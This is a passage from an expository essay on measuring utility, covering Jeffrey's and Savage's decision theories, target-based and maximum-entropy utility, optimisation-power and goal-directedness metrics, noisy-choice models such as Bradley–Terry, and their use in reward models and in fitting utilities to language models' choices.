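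*Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2022) gives an example with three outcomes, in a model that combines Savage's fixed list of outcomes with Jeffrey's preferences between events. Equal probabilities with utilities of 0, 1/2 and 1 yield the same preferences as probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 with utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1. The new probabilities are the Q we got above by adding 1 to each utility, so a measure that seemed to describe the agent's desires can also describe its beliefs. The next table adds two more extreme descriptions of the same agent, with the worst utility set to 0 and the best to 1.

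| Probabilities of a, b, c | Utilities of a, b, c | Desirability of "a or c" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0.50, 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 | 0, 0.75, 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.03, 0.33, 0.63 | 0, 0.95, 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.63, 0.33, 0.03 | 0, 0.05, 1 | 0.05 |

In every row, "a or c" is exactly as good as b. The agent in the third row thinks c is much more likely than a and gains little by getting c instead of b, while the agent in the fourth row expects a and would gain a great deal from c. Samet and Schmeidler call the third row's change in probability more "optimistic" and the matching utilities more "content", and prove that the two always balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the possible descriptions may even disagree about which of two propositions is more probable.

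Some quantities are the same in every row. The probability of b is always 1/3, because b is exactly as good as the agent's overall prospects, and Broome notes that the probabilities of such propositions cannot change. Samet and Schmeidler also identify a product that never varies. With three outcomes, it is the utility step from b to c divided by the step from a to b, times the probability of c divided by the probability of a. This is 1 times 1 in the first row and 1/3 times 3 in the second. The product does not depend on a choice of unit or zero, so it is the kind of fixed number needed to ground utility. But it combines belief and desire, so it cannot be used to measure either one separately.

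The utilities 0, 3/4 and 1 are consistent with the earlier result that an agent who is indifferent between b and an even gamble on a and c must value b halfway between them. That result doesn't apply here because "a or c" is an even gamble only when a and c are equally probable, and in the second row the odds are three to one in favour of c. If we also knew how the agent ranks b against a gamble with known odds, we could eliminate all but one row. Jeffrey's theory does without such gambles, so it allows a wider range of descriptions.

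The preferences alone determine the probabilities in only one case, when desirability has no upper or lower limit. P′ has to be positive, so γU + δ has to be positive for every proposition. A positive γ would make this expression negative for some sufficiently bad proposition, and a negative γ would make it negative for some sufficiently good one, so γ must be 0. The probabilities are then unique, but desirability still has the form αU + β, with an arbitrary unit and zero.

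The freedom to transform desirabilities returns if they are limited on even one side. Desirabilities of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on have no upper limit, but the transformation U/(1 + U) turns them into 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, which stay below 1. Broome concludes that unbounded desirability need not mean extreme desirability. He also finds no intuitive description of preferences that are unbounded in both directions. Jeffrey gave an exact condition for them, but Broome calls it opaque, so it would be hard to tell whether a given person's preferences meet it.

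### Two paths, before and after rotation

We can draw each proposition as an arrow from the origin, with P as its horizontal coordinate and Q as its vertical one. The arrow's slope is the proposition's desirability. If A and B are mutually exclusive, the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of the arrows for A and B. Rotating all the arrows together changes the probabilities and desirabilities, but as long as every arrow still points to the right, the slopes stay in the same order and the preferences don't change.

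A traveller at a fork does not know which of two worlds she is in. In L-world, the left path leads to a rich and generous city (utility 1) and the right path to bandit country (−1). In R-world, the right path leads to a pleasant village (0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). The worlds are equally probable, and she gives each path a probability of 1/2 in both. The table shows her situation before and after an anticlockwise rotation of 30 degrees, with the new probabilities rescaled to sum to 1.

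| Proposition | P before | U before | P after | U after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-world, left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| L-world, right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| R-world, left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| R-world, right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| Left | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Right | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

She prefers the left path on both descriptions. After the rotation, however, her beliefs are peculiar, because going left is now evidence that she is in R-world, where left is the wrong way. The probability of R-world given "left" has risen from 0.5 to 0.75, so she is less likely to choose well. Her stakes have grown to compensate. The difference between the paths has doubled from 2 to 4 in L-world, but has grown only from 1 to 1.45 in R-world.

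The arrow for the city has a slope of 1, so it points 45 degrees above the horizontal. Rotating the picture counterclockwise by more than 45 degrees would tip this arrow past the vertical and give the city a negative probability. If arrows came arbitrarily close to the vertical in both directions, no rotation would be possible. This is the geometric version of the argument about unbounded desirability.

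The traveller may well know that her choice of path is no evidence about which world she is in. If so, the rotated description misrepresents her beliefs. All her preferences between propositions together cannot determine γ, but in this example, also requiring the path and the world to be independent forces γ to be 0 and restores the original probabilities.

Savage's theory similarly requires that the probabilities of states of the world not depend on the agent's actions. Jeffrey's theory allows this dependence, which has a well-known drawback. In Broome's example, twins who think alike each choose whether to act nice or nasty. A twin earns more by acting nasty, whatever the other does, but each gets 5 if both act nice and only 1 if both act nasty. Because one twin's niceness is evidence of the other's, acting nice can have the higher desirability in Jeffrey's theory, although it has no effect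 on the other twin. Broome accepts that this may be a flaw in a theory of decision, but thinks the theory is sound as an account of how good it would be for a proposition to be true.

### Can belief be separated from desire?

The rotation suggests that probability and utility are meaningless in isolation, and that only the pair is real. This follows if preferences between propositions are the only evidence about an agent's mind. Economists have traditionally been sceptical of talk about beliefs and desires that goes beyond preferences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this scepticism may be one of the main reasons they have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory.

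In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce (1999) rejects the restriction. He considers it a mistake to reduce the laws of rational belief to those of rational desire, and adds a second ranking, of propositions by how likely the agent finds them. This ranking has its own axioms, and a further axiom makes it cohere with the agent's preferences. Suppose X₁ is as good as Y₁, X₂ is as good as Y₂, and X₁ and Y₁ are better than X₂ and Y₂. If X₂ and Y₂ are equally likely, the agent must prefer "X₁ or X₂" to "Y₁ or Y₂" exactly when it finds X₁ more likely than Y₁. With these additions, Joyce proves that probability is unique and that utility is unique apart from its unit and zero.

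The example with three outcomes shows how the second ranking helps. An agent that finds a and c equally likely fits only the first row of the table. If it finds c more likely than a, that rules out the first and last rows but leaves many others. A complete ranking of enough propositions rules out all but one. *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (Joyce 2000) therefore argues that Jeffrey's non-uniqueness problem "can be finessed". Richard Bradley reached the same degree of uniqueness by instead extending the agent's preferences to conditional propositions of the form "if A, then B".

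One can also start with belief alone. The opening chapters of *Probability Theory* (Jaynes, 1996) cover the rules of plausible reasoning, including the theorems of the physicist Richard Cox, which derive the laws of probability from requirements of consistency. Decision theory does not appear until chapter 13, which considers a robot that tests a batch of goods and must accept it, reject it or test again. The laws of probability alone do not determine how sure the robot should be before it decides, because that also depends on the costs of mistakes and of further tests.

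*An Adaption of the Jaynes Decision Algorithm* (2007) sets out the resulting procedure. The decision-maker lists the possible states of nature, gives them the prior probabilities with the highest entropy that its information allows, and updates these with Bayes' theorem. It then lists the possible decisions, specifies a loss function that expresses its goals, and picks the decision with the smallest expected loss. Because the decision-maker fixes the probabilities before introducing the loss function, it cannot adjust one to compensate for the other. But the procedure takes the loss function as given, in any positive unit. Some arbitrariness can also remain in the priors. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, describes maximum entropy as only one step towards removing it.

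Jaynes's separation of probability from loss works because the probabilities are justified independently. Without that justification, a decision based on expected loss reveals only the product of probability and loss in each state. Doubling a state's probability relative to the others and halving its losses leaves every comparison between decisions unchanged.

Financial markets are a practical example of this. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, but an extra pound is worth twice as much to investors in a bad year, when they are poorer. Leaving interest aside, they will pay about 67p for a contract that pays £1 in a bad year and nothing otherwise, and 33p for one that pays £1 in a good year. Investors would set the same prices if they valued a pound equally in all years but thought a bad year had a probability of 2/3. Analysts call this adjusted distribution the risk-neutral measure,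 and price other contracts by averaging their payments under it. A contract that pays £3 in a good year and nothing in a bad one costs £1, although its average payment under the actual probabilities is £1.50.

The risk-neutral probability is proportional to the actual probability multiplied by the value of an extra pound, much as q was p multiplied by u. If traders can buy and sell every pattern of payments, and no combination of trades yields a riskless profit, market prices determine the risk-neutral probability uniquely, but they do not determine the actual probability or the value of an extra pound separately. The same 67p is compatible with a bad-year probability of 2/3 and a pound always worth the same, or with a probability of 4/5 and a pound worth half as much in bad years.

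Records of past years can help decide between these explanations. If they support an even chance of a good or bad year, the prices imply that an extra pound is worth twice as much in a bad year as in a good one. This factor of two is a ratio of utility differences, so it cannot determine the unit of utility.

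## Can an outcome's rank among the alternatives supply the scale?

A positive affine transformation preserves the order of outcomes, so a measure built on rank does not depend on the unit or zero of utility. Rank also converts easily into a proportion, and then into a probability or a number of bits. But rank alone cannot distinguish an agent with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 from one with utilities of 0, 1 and 3.

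### The chance of meeting a target

*Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) distinguishes such agents by giving each an uncertain target. If we set the worst outcome's utility to 0 and the best outcome's to 1, utility rises from 0 to 1 as outcomes improve, just as a cumulative distribution function does. Such a function gives the probability that a random quantity is no greater than a given value. We can therefore always find a random target, independent of the agent's gambles, such that u(x) is the probability that x is at least as good as the target. The expected utility of a gamble is then the probability that its result meets the target.

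The utilities 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 1/2 and 1, so the target is b half the time and c half the time. Outcome b meets it with probability 1/2, and so does an even gamble between a and c. The utilities 0, 1 and 3 become 0, 1/3 and 1, so the target is b with probability 1/3 and c with probability 2/3. Outcome b then meets it with probability 1/3, and the gamble is better because it still meets it with probability 1/2. The two agents differ only in the distribution of the target, which contains all the information that was in the utilities beyond the order of the outcomes.

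This offers an explanation of why utility seems to be only an order when we compare outcomes but has meaningful gaps when we compare gambles. Whether a result meets the target depends only on order, but the probability that it does lies on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. The gap u(c) − u(b) is the probability that the target is better than b and no better than c. Castagnoli and Li Calzi call this scale a "probability rod".

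Like any scale that runs from the worst outcome to the best, the rod depends on the list of outcomes. Adding an outcome d with a utility of 4 to the first agent's list lowers the chance that b meets the target from 1/2 to 1/4.

An agent's attitude to risk also depends on the target's probability distribution. If the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between £0 and £100, a certain £50 is as good as an even chance of £100 or nothing. If there is a 70% chance that the target is £50 or less, the certain £50 meets it 70% of the time and the gamble only 50%, so the agent takes the £50. Castagnoli and Li Calzi call such a target a pessimistic benchmark, because low values are the most likely. If the target is probably close to the agent's present wealth, the agent is cautious about gains and takes risks over losses, a pattern that psychologists have often reported.

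It is less clear whether the target corresponds to anything in the world. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that it could be what the agent would get by not gambling, a survival threshold the agent doesn't know exactly, or the prize someone in its position could fairly expect. They admit that none of these fully convinces them.

Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, prove the same equivalence for Savage's theory, in which the probabilities are the agent's own. Choices that obey Savage's axioms therefore cannot show whether an agent is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting a target. They point out that the utility of an outcome x, when measured with gambles, is already a probability. It is the chance of winning at which the agent is indifferent between x and a gamble that gives the best outcome for a win and the worst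 for a loss. Introducing a target makes this the probability of a potentially observable event, that x meets the target.

Sometimes there is such an event. Bordley and LiCalzi mention firms that must guess their customers' requirements. Suppose a firm's records show that none of its customers accept quality a, half accept b and all accept c. If the firm wants only to satisfy the next customer, its utilities for a, b and c are 0, 1/2 and 1, and their unit is the probability of a real event, the customer's acceptance. But if the firm would rather take an even gamble between a and c than supply b, it cares about something besides satisfying the customer, and the records don't show what.

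Bordley and LiCalzi also propose asking people to draw the distribution of their target. If the drawings predicted choices between gambles, the target would be more than another name for the utility function. The method also covers cases where a single utility function fails. For example, a given return on shares may meet an investor's target when inflation is low and miss it when inflation is high, so the investor needs a separate target for each level of inflation.

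Assuming that an agent knows nothing about its target isn't enough to select one utility function. Castagnoli and Li Calzi consider such an agent and give it a noninformative prior, a distribution that statisticians use to avoid favouring any value. If the prior is neutral about the target's location, the utility function is linear or exponential. If it is neutral about the target's scale, the function is power or logarithmic. The exponential and power functions each have a free parameter that determines how cautious the agent is.

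### The flattest utility function

Abbas (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Utility*, offers a rule that does select one, meant for an analyst who knows the order of a person's preferences but little else. The analyst again sets the worst utility to 0 and the best to 1. The steps in utility between neighbouring outcomes are never negative and add up to 1, like probabilities, so they have an entropy. The analyst then chooses the steps with the highest entropy compatible with what they know.

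If the analyst knows only the order, the rule makes all steps equal. For a, b and c, steps of 1/2 and 1/2 have an entropy of 1 bit, while steps of 1/3 and 2/3 have 0.918 bits, so the rule assigns utilities of 0, 1/2 and 1. Abbas reaches the same result by averaging over all sets of steps that fit the order, treating each as equally likely. The mathematics resembles that of the target, but he rejects the idea that utility is the probability of meeting a target. He holds that utilities describe only preferences, which keeps them separate from beliefs.

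These numbers are right for the first of our two agents and wrong for the second, but the analyst can correct them by learning more. If the second agent says that b is exactly as good as a one-in-three chance of c (with a as the alternative), the steps must be 1/3 and 2/3. A single observed choice may not be enough, however, because Abbas treats a choice as evidence that the chosen gamble is at least as good as the other option. If the second agent takes the even gamble over b, the analyst learns that u(b) is at most 1/2. The flattest steps still put u(b) at exactly 1/2, which implies that the agent is indifferent between the two options even though it has picked one.

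"Flattest" also has no meaning until someone says what the utility function should be flat over. Abbas borrows an example from the decision analyst Ronald Howard, in which Kim is planning a party and assigns six possible outcomes values from $0 to $100. The next table compares utilities that rise equally from each outcome to the next, utilities that rise equally with each dollar, and the utilities Kim gave.

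| Result | Value to Kim | Flat over the six results | Flat over dollars | Kim's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoors, rain | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Porch, rain | $20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Indoors, sun | $40 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| Indoors, rain | $50 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Porch, sun | $90 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Outdoors, sun | $100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two flat versions lead to different choices. Suppose Kim can have either an indoor party in the rain for certain, or a gamble with a 55% chance of the best party and a 45% chance of the worst. The certain party scores higher on the first version (0.6 against 0.55), but the gamble scores higher on the second (0.55 against 0.5). The certain party also scores higher on Kim's own utilities.

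Abbas's medical example has the same feature. A patient facing surgery values a result at health × consumption^η, where η is a constant. If utility rises at a constant rate with this value, it is linear in health, but with η = 0.7 half the maximum consumption has a utility of 0.62 instead of 0.5, so utility can't rise at a constant rate with both value and consumption.

Near-duplicates are also a problem. If we add an outcome b⁺ that is a penny better than b, equal steps put a, b, b⁺ and c at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the extra penny counts for as much as the difference between a and b. An exact tie would not cause this problem, because the analyst would know that the step is zero. Abbas makes the underlying assumption explicit when he generalises the rule. The analyst picks a reference shape and chooses the steps that diverge least from it, and maximum entropy is the special case in which that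 shape is uniform. To add the information that Kim is cautious, Abbas replaces the uniform shape with a logarithmic one.

### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, used rank to measure how strongly a process steers the world towards what it prefers. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he counts the possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the number of all possible outcomes, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm of the result. An outcome in the best eighth scores at least 3 bits. If some outcomes would be more likely than others without optimisation, a probability measure replaces the count.

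The score is the surprisal of the event "something at least this good", not of the outcome itself. It also reverses the idea that utility is the logarithm of a probability, because an outcome scores highly when chance would rarely produce anything as good.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 forum post, extends the definition to actions by averaging the scores of their possible results. The next table gives the resulting scores for a, b, c and the even gamble between a and c under four reference distributions.

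| Reference probabilities of a, b, c | a | b | c | Even gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0.585 | 1.585 | 0.792 |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0 | 0.415 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3/4, 3/16, 1/16 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Rescaling the utilities doesn't change any row. In the first row, however, b scores less than the gamble, although the agent with utilities 0, 1 and 2 finds them equally good. The scores would be the same for an agent with utilities 0, 1.9 and 2, who would find b almost as good as c and much better than the gamble. Using rank removes the arbitrary unit, but it also removes the information about attitudes to gambles. Quantile rewards in AI training involve the same trade-off.

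The second row shows what happens if we split b into weekday and weekend versions, as we did with c in the first section, and count each of them. The score of b falls from 0.585 to 0.415 bits and that of c rises from 1.585 to 2, although nothing has happened except a change of description. (Duplicated options can cause similar trouble when one combines the utilities of several agents.)

The third row uses the agent's habit from the first section. Its scores of 0, 1 and 2 bits match the utilities, and b is as good as the gamble. The match is a coincidence, since an agent with the same habit and utilities of 0, 1 and 3 would get the same scores. We can make the scores proportional to any utility function. First we shift the utilities so that the worst is 0, and then we set the probability of doing at least as well as x to 2 to the power −u(x)/τ. The reference distribution then encodes the preferences,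 as the target did, and we can still choose any positive τ. The fourth row halves τ, which doubles every score and leaves the preferences unchanged.

Yudkowsky intended his score for a different use: it measures how surprised an observer should be by a result if no optimiser is present, so a high score is evidence that there is one. A commenter objected that the probability of doing at least this well is the wrong quantity for this. If every optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though a result at least that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries.

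Yudkowsky also suggests ranking plans by their expected utility when the observer knows the utility function. Suppose the plans are a, b, c and the even gamble, with equal weight. Three of the four are at least as good as b, and the same three are at least as good as the gamble, so both score 0.415 bits, while a scores 0 and c scores 2. The ranking of plans is now correct because expected utility produced it. But the gamble's score is no longer the average of a's and c's scores, which is 1, so these bits are not utilities. Adding another plan also changes the scores.

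### Putting the gaps back

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* starts by replacing the count of outcomes with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. This solves the splitting problem, because the two versions of b together have the same default probability as b had alone.

Using an outcome's rank also moves the difficulty into the choice of default. One commenter observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the same result should take more optimisation in the desert. To say how much more, we need to know how likely tacos are to turn up in each place by default, which the commenter considered the entire problem. Another commenter objected that somebody who understood a system completely would never be surprised by it, and so would never count it as an optimiser. The reply was that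 surprise is measured against the belief that no optimiser is present, whatever the observer actually knows.

The post then proposes a measure that reflects how much better one outcome is than another. The motivation is that getting the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. With every utility measured relative to the worst outcome, the score is minus the logarithm of the fraction of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved.

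If a, b and c have equal default probabilities and utilities of 0, 1 and 2, c accounts for two thirds of the total and scores 0.585 bits. Multiplying the utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the scores. But b scores 0 wherever it lies between a and c, because b and c together account for the whole total. The measure therefore doesn't capture the idea that motivated it. It also gives c a lower score the better c is. With utilities of 0, 1 and 100, c accounts for 99% of the total and scores 0.014 bits.

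The post rejects the measure for another reason, its sensitivity to the worst outcome, even an imaginary one with a probability of zero. If we add an impossible outcome with a utility of −98, then a, b and c have utilities of 98, 99 and 100 relative to it, and the scores of b and c rise to 0.58 and 1.57 bits, almost the same as with rank alone. On the post's verbal definition, such an addition moves the score up towards the rank-based one, although the post claims that it can make the score arbitrarily low. The post also rules out johnswentworth's description lengths, because they depend on the unit of utility. It ends without a measure that meets all its requirements.

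### Fitting the temperature to the behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid the problem of units by asking how well a utility function predicts what a system does. For each level of expected utility that the system could achieve, they find the policy that achieves it while being otherwise as random as possible. They then pick whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices. The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the improvement over a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely. For a single decision with n possible actions,

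MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(action) + ln n]

where the expectation is over the system's actual choices and π_β gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). This is the noisy-choice formula with equal reference probabilities and β in place of 1/τ. With several decisions, the improvements add up.

Their example is a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time, with a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best fit is β = ln 2, a temperature of about 1.44, which predicts the 80% exactly. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50 nats, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so its MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

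An older method for inferring goals from behaviour has no adjustable β once the utility function is specified. MacDermott and colleagues show that doubling the utilities in that method raises the average log-probability for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse wanted the cheese more. For the 80% mouse, it lowers the average from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than a coin toss. With MEG, doubling the utilities only halves the fitted β. MacDermott and colleagues prove that replacing U by aU + b leaves the MEG score unchanged for every b and every nonzero a.

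This includes negative values of a, which reverse the preferences. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because a negative β predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give the score a minus sign when a system does worse than chance.

Unlike optimisation power, MEG depends on the gaps between utilities as well as their order. For the noisy agent from the first section, which chooses a, b and c 9%, 24% and 67% of the time, MEG is 0.266 nats if the utilities are 0, 1 and 2. It falls to 0.260 nats if they are 0, 1 and 3, because the best fit is slightly worse. However, fitting the temperature cancels the unit of utility without replacing it. MEG measures the agent's behaviour as a whole and doesn't give b or c a value in nats.

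The equal probabilities in the baseline are also a reference distribution, and they depend on how we list the actions. If we divide "away from the cheese" into two paths, the 80% mouse's score rises from 0.19 to 0.46 nats. If we divide "towards the cheese" into two paths that the mouse uses equally, the score falls to 0.04 nats. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score can depend on how finely we divide actions and outcomes.

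One test of MEG used CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without being blown off a cliff. An optimal agent's score fell towards zero as it was made to act at random more often. Enlarging the goal from one square to four also lowered the score, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

A search over many utility functions for the one that best predicted the agent's behaviour still gave a high score with the larger goal. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the one it was optimising.

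## Does inconsistency in choice fix the unit of utility?

MEG fits a temperature to an agent's behaviour, which cancels the unit of utility. We could instead use the noise in the agent's choices as the unit. An agent that picks c over b three times in four seems to see a smaller gap in utility between them than one that picks c 99 times in 100, so how often an agent picks b gives a measure of the gap.

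### Three models of noisy choice

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a measure of this kind in 1927. In his model, the value a person attaches to an option varies from moment to moment around a fixed mean, and the person picks whichever option has the higher value at the time. If the values of x and y follow independent normal distributions with means μ and variances σ², then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

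where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The larger the gap between the means relative to the noise, the more consistent the choices.

In 1959, the psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from a different assumption, that adding or removing other options doesn't change the ratio between the chances of choosing x and y. Every option then has a positive weight, and the agent chooses options in proportion to their weights. If we call the logarithm of the weight the utility, this is the noisy-choice formula with equal reference probabilities and a temperature of 1. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, is the case with two options:

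P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

Solving for the utilities gives u(x) − u(y) = ln(P/(1 − P)), so the difference in utility is the log-odds of choosing x over y. The table converts some choice frequencies into log-odds and into Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, in which a gap of 400 means odds of ten to one. The last column gives the gap in Thurstone's model, in standard deviations of the difference between the two values.

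| Chance of choosing x over y | Log-odds in nats | In bits | In Elo points | Thurstone's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1 | 1.44 | 174 | 0.62 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.58 | 191 | 0.67 |
| 88% | 2 | 2.89 | 347 | 1.18 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.17 | 382 | 1.28 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 6.63 | 798 | 2.33 |

Utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for a, b and c now imply that the agent picks c over b 73% of the time, while utilities of 0, 2 and 4 imply 88%. Both sets represent the same preferences between gambles. Anyone who watches enough choices can still tell them apart, though the zero of the utility scale remains arbitrary.

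The model can also turn out to be wrong. If the agent picks b over a in 75% of choices, and c over b in 75%, the log-odds add up to 2.20 nats, so it should pick c over a in 90%. If it does so in only 80%, no utilities fit all three rates.

Thurstone's model with equal variances predicts 91% in this case, which is hard to distinguish from 90%. The two models differ more when some choices are lopsided. Suppose the agent picks b over a 75% of the time and c over b 99% of the time. The utility difference between a and b is then 19% of the difference between a and c in the Bradley–Terry model and 22% in Thurstone's. An expected-utility maximiser would accept a gamble between a and c in place of b once the chance of c reached that percentage. The choice of noise distribution therefore affects the relative sizes of utility differences as well as the unit. To find out which model is right, we would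 have to distinguish a 99.7% chance of choosing c over a from a 99.9% chance.

### The just-noticeable difference

The idea that imperfect discrimination supplies a unit is older than these models. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner studied the smallest increase in a stimulus, such as a weight, that people can detect. Psychologists call this the just-noticeable difference and typically define it as the increase people detect 75% of the time. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth suggested using the same unit for pleasure. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) note that this was a way to put Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism into practice.

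In the Bradley–Terry model, one just-noticeable difference is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, if the threshold is choosing the preferred option 75% of the time. A 90% threshold would make it 2.20 nats. The threshold is a convention, but as long as everyone's choices follow the same model, changing it multiplies everyone's unit by the same factor and doesn't affect comparisons between people.

A person with such a threshold has intransitive indifference. For example, most people can't taste one extra grain of sugar in their coffee, but they can taste a thousand. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) show in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* that a utility function is almost unique if it has to represent which differences a person can notice, because stretching part of the scale would turn unnoticeable steps into noticeable ones. They also prove that, under a weak condition on society's preferences,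 society must maximise a weighted sum of utilities, in which each person's weight is the inverse of their just-noticeable difference.

Suppose Ann assigns options a, b and c utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and can just notice a difference of 1, while Ben assigns them 10, 30 and 50 and can just notice a difference of 10. The step from b to c is then one just-noticeable difference for Ann and two for Ben. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 20 would also multiply his just-noticeable difference by 20, so the step would still count as two.

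In *Bentham or Bergson?*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1975) had already derived an unweighted sum of utilities from people's limited sensitivity. The argument, which Ng (1990) defends, relies on the principle that society should prefer x to y if at least half its members prefer x and nobody prefers y. Suppose a policy in a society of two gives Ann a gain she can just notice and Ben a loss slightly too small for him to notice. Ann prefers the policy and Ben is indifferent, so society should prefer it. If Ann's gain is instead slightly too small to notice and Ben's loss is just noticeable, society should reject the policy. At the boundary between these cases, one just-noticeable step for Ann offsets one for Ben, and repeating the exchange extends the result to larger gains and losses.

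Ng's principle provides the comparison between people by letting a gain that one person notices outweigh a loss that another doesn't. This gives more weight to people who discriminate more finely. If Ben can distinguish twice as many grades of wine as Ann, replacing the worst bottle with the best counts twice as much for him as for her, even if she would enjoy the change more.

### Changes in noise without changes in value

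An agent that always chooses consistently has no finite utility scale, because the log-odds of a choice it always makes are infinite. An analyst who sees it choose c over b 20 times out of 20 can keep improving the fit by widening the gap between their utilities. One remedy is to add half an imaginary choice to each option's count, which puts the gap at ln(20.5/0.5), or 3.71 nats. After 200 choices out of 200, the same remedy gives a gap of 5.99 nats, which is larger only because the analyst asked more questions.

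Noise can also change for reasons unrelated to values. Suppose a rested person picks b over a, and c over b, 73% of the time. If fatigue or a deadline doubles the temperature, both rates fall to 62%, and the log-odds utilities shrink from 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 0.5 and 1. The person still wants the same things in the same proportions, but in a sum of just-noticeable differences they now count for half as much. (Some theories derive this noise from the cost of processing information.)

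Even in a single sitting, the noise may depend on which options the person compares. Someone might choose a trip to Paris over a trip to Rome half the time. They would almost always choose Paris with an extra pound over Paris without it, but would still choose Paris with the pound over Rome only about half the time. The Bradley–Terry model can't fit these choices. It would give Paris and Rome equal utilities, so it would have to predict that the person chooses Paris with the pound equally often over either one. Thurstone's model can fit them if the values of the two Paris trips rise and fall together, so that their noise cancels. But then the noise differs from pair to pair, so it doesn't provide a common unit.

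Log-odds utilities may also conflict with choices between gambles. Suppose an agent has utilities of 0, 1 and 4 for a, b and c and ranks gambles by expected utility, but its log-odds of picking one option over another equal the difference between the square roots of their expected utilities. It picks b over a, and c over b, 73% of the time, so its log-odds utilities are 0, 1 and 2. These imply that b is exactly as good as an even gamble between a and c. But the gamble has an expected utility of 2, and the agent picks it over b 60% of the time. Choices between outcomes alone don't reveal this conflict, so log-odds can serve as utilities only if they also predict choices between gambles.

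### Reward models and pooled comparisons

Data from several people are also ambiguous. If 75 out of 100 people choose x over y, the log-odds are 1.10 nats. Each person might choose x three quarters of the time, or 75 people might always choose x and 25 always choose y. In the second case nobody's choices are noisy, and the unit measures how much people disagree. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases.

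Pooling people's choices can produce a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. If one person ranks a over b over c, another b over c over a, and a third c over a over b, then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three options the same utility, although each person has a definite ranking.

Developers of language models often pool comparisons in this way. They ask people which of two responses to a prompt is better, and train a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score r. The training minimises the average of

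ln(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(preferred)))

which is the surprisal, in nats, of the annotator's choice under the Bradley–Terry model. (Direct preference optimisation uses the same model of choice without training a separate reward model.) The reward therefore comes in nats of annotator agreement. If annotators prefer one response to another 75% of the time, the best-fitting gap in reward is 1.10. Adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the result, so each prompt has its own arbitrary zero.

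Careless labels shrink reward gaps unevenly. Suppose annotators decide a fifth of their labels by tossing a coin. An agreement rate of 75% then falls to 70%, and the reward gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85. An agreement rate of 99% falls to 89%, and the gap falls by more than half, from 4.60 to 2.11. When annotators are unanimous, the best-fitting gap is infinite, so the gap that training actually produces depends on details such as how long the training lasts.

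### Utilities fitted to language models' choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of language models. They took 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They collected 20 answers for each pair, ten in each order, and used 8,965 pairs to estimate a mean and a variance for every outcome.

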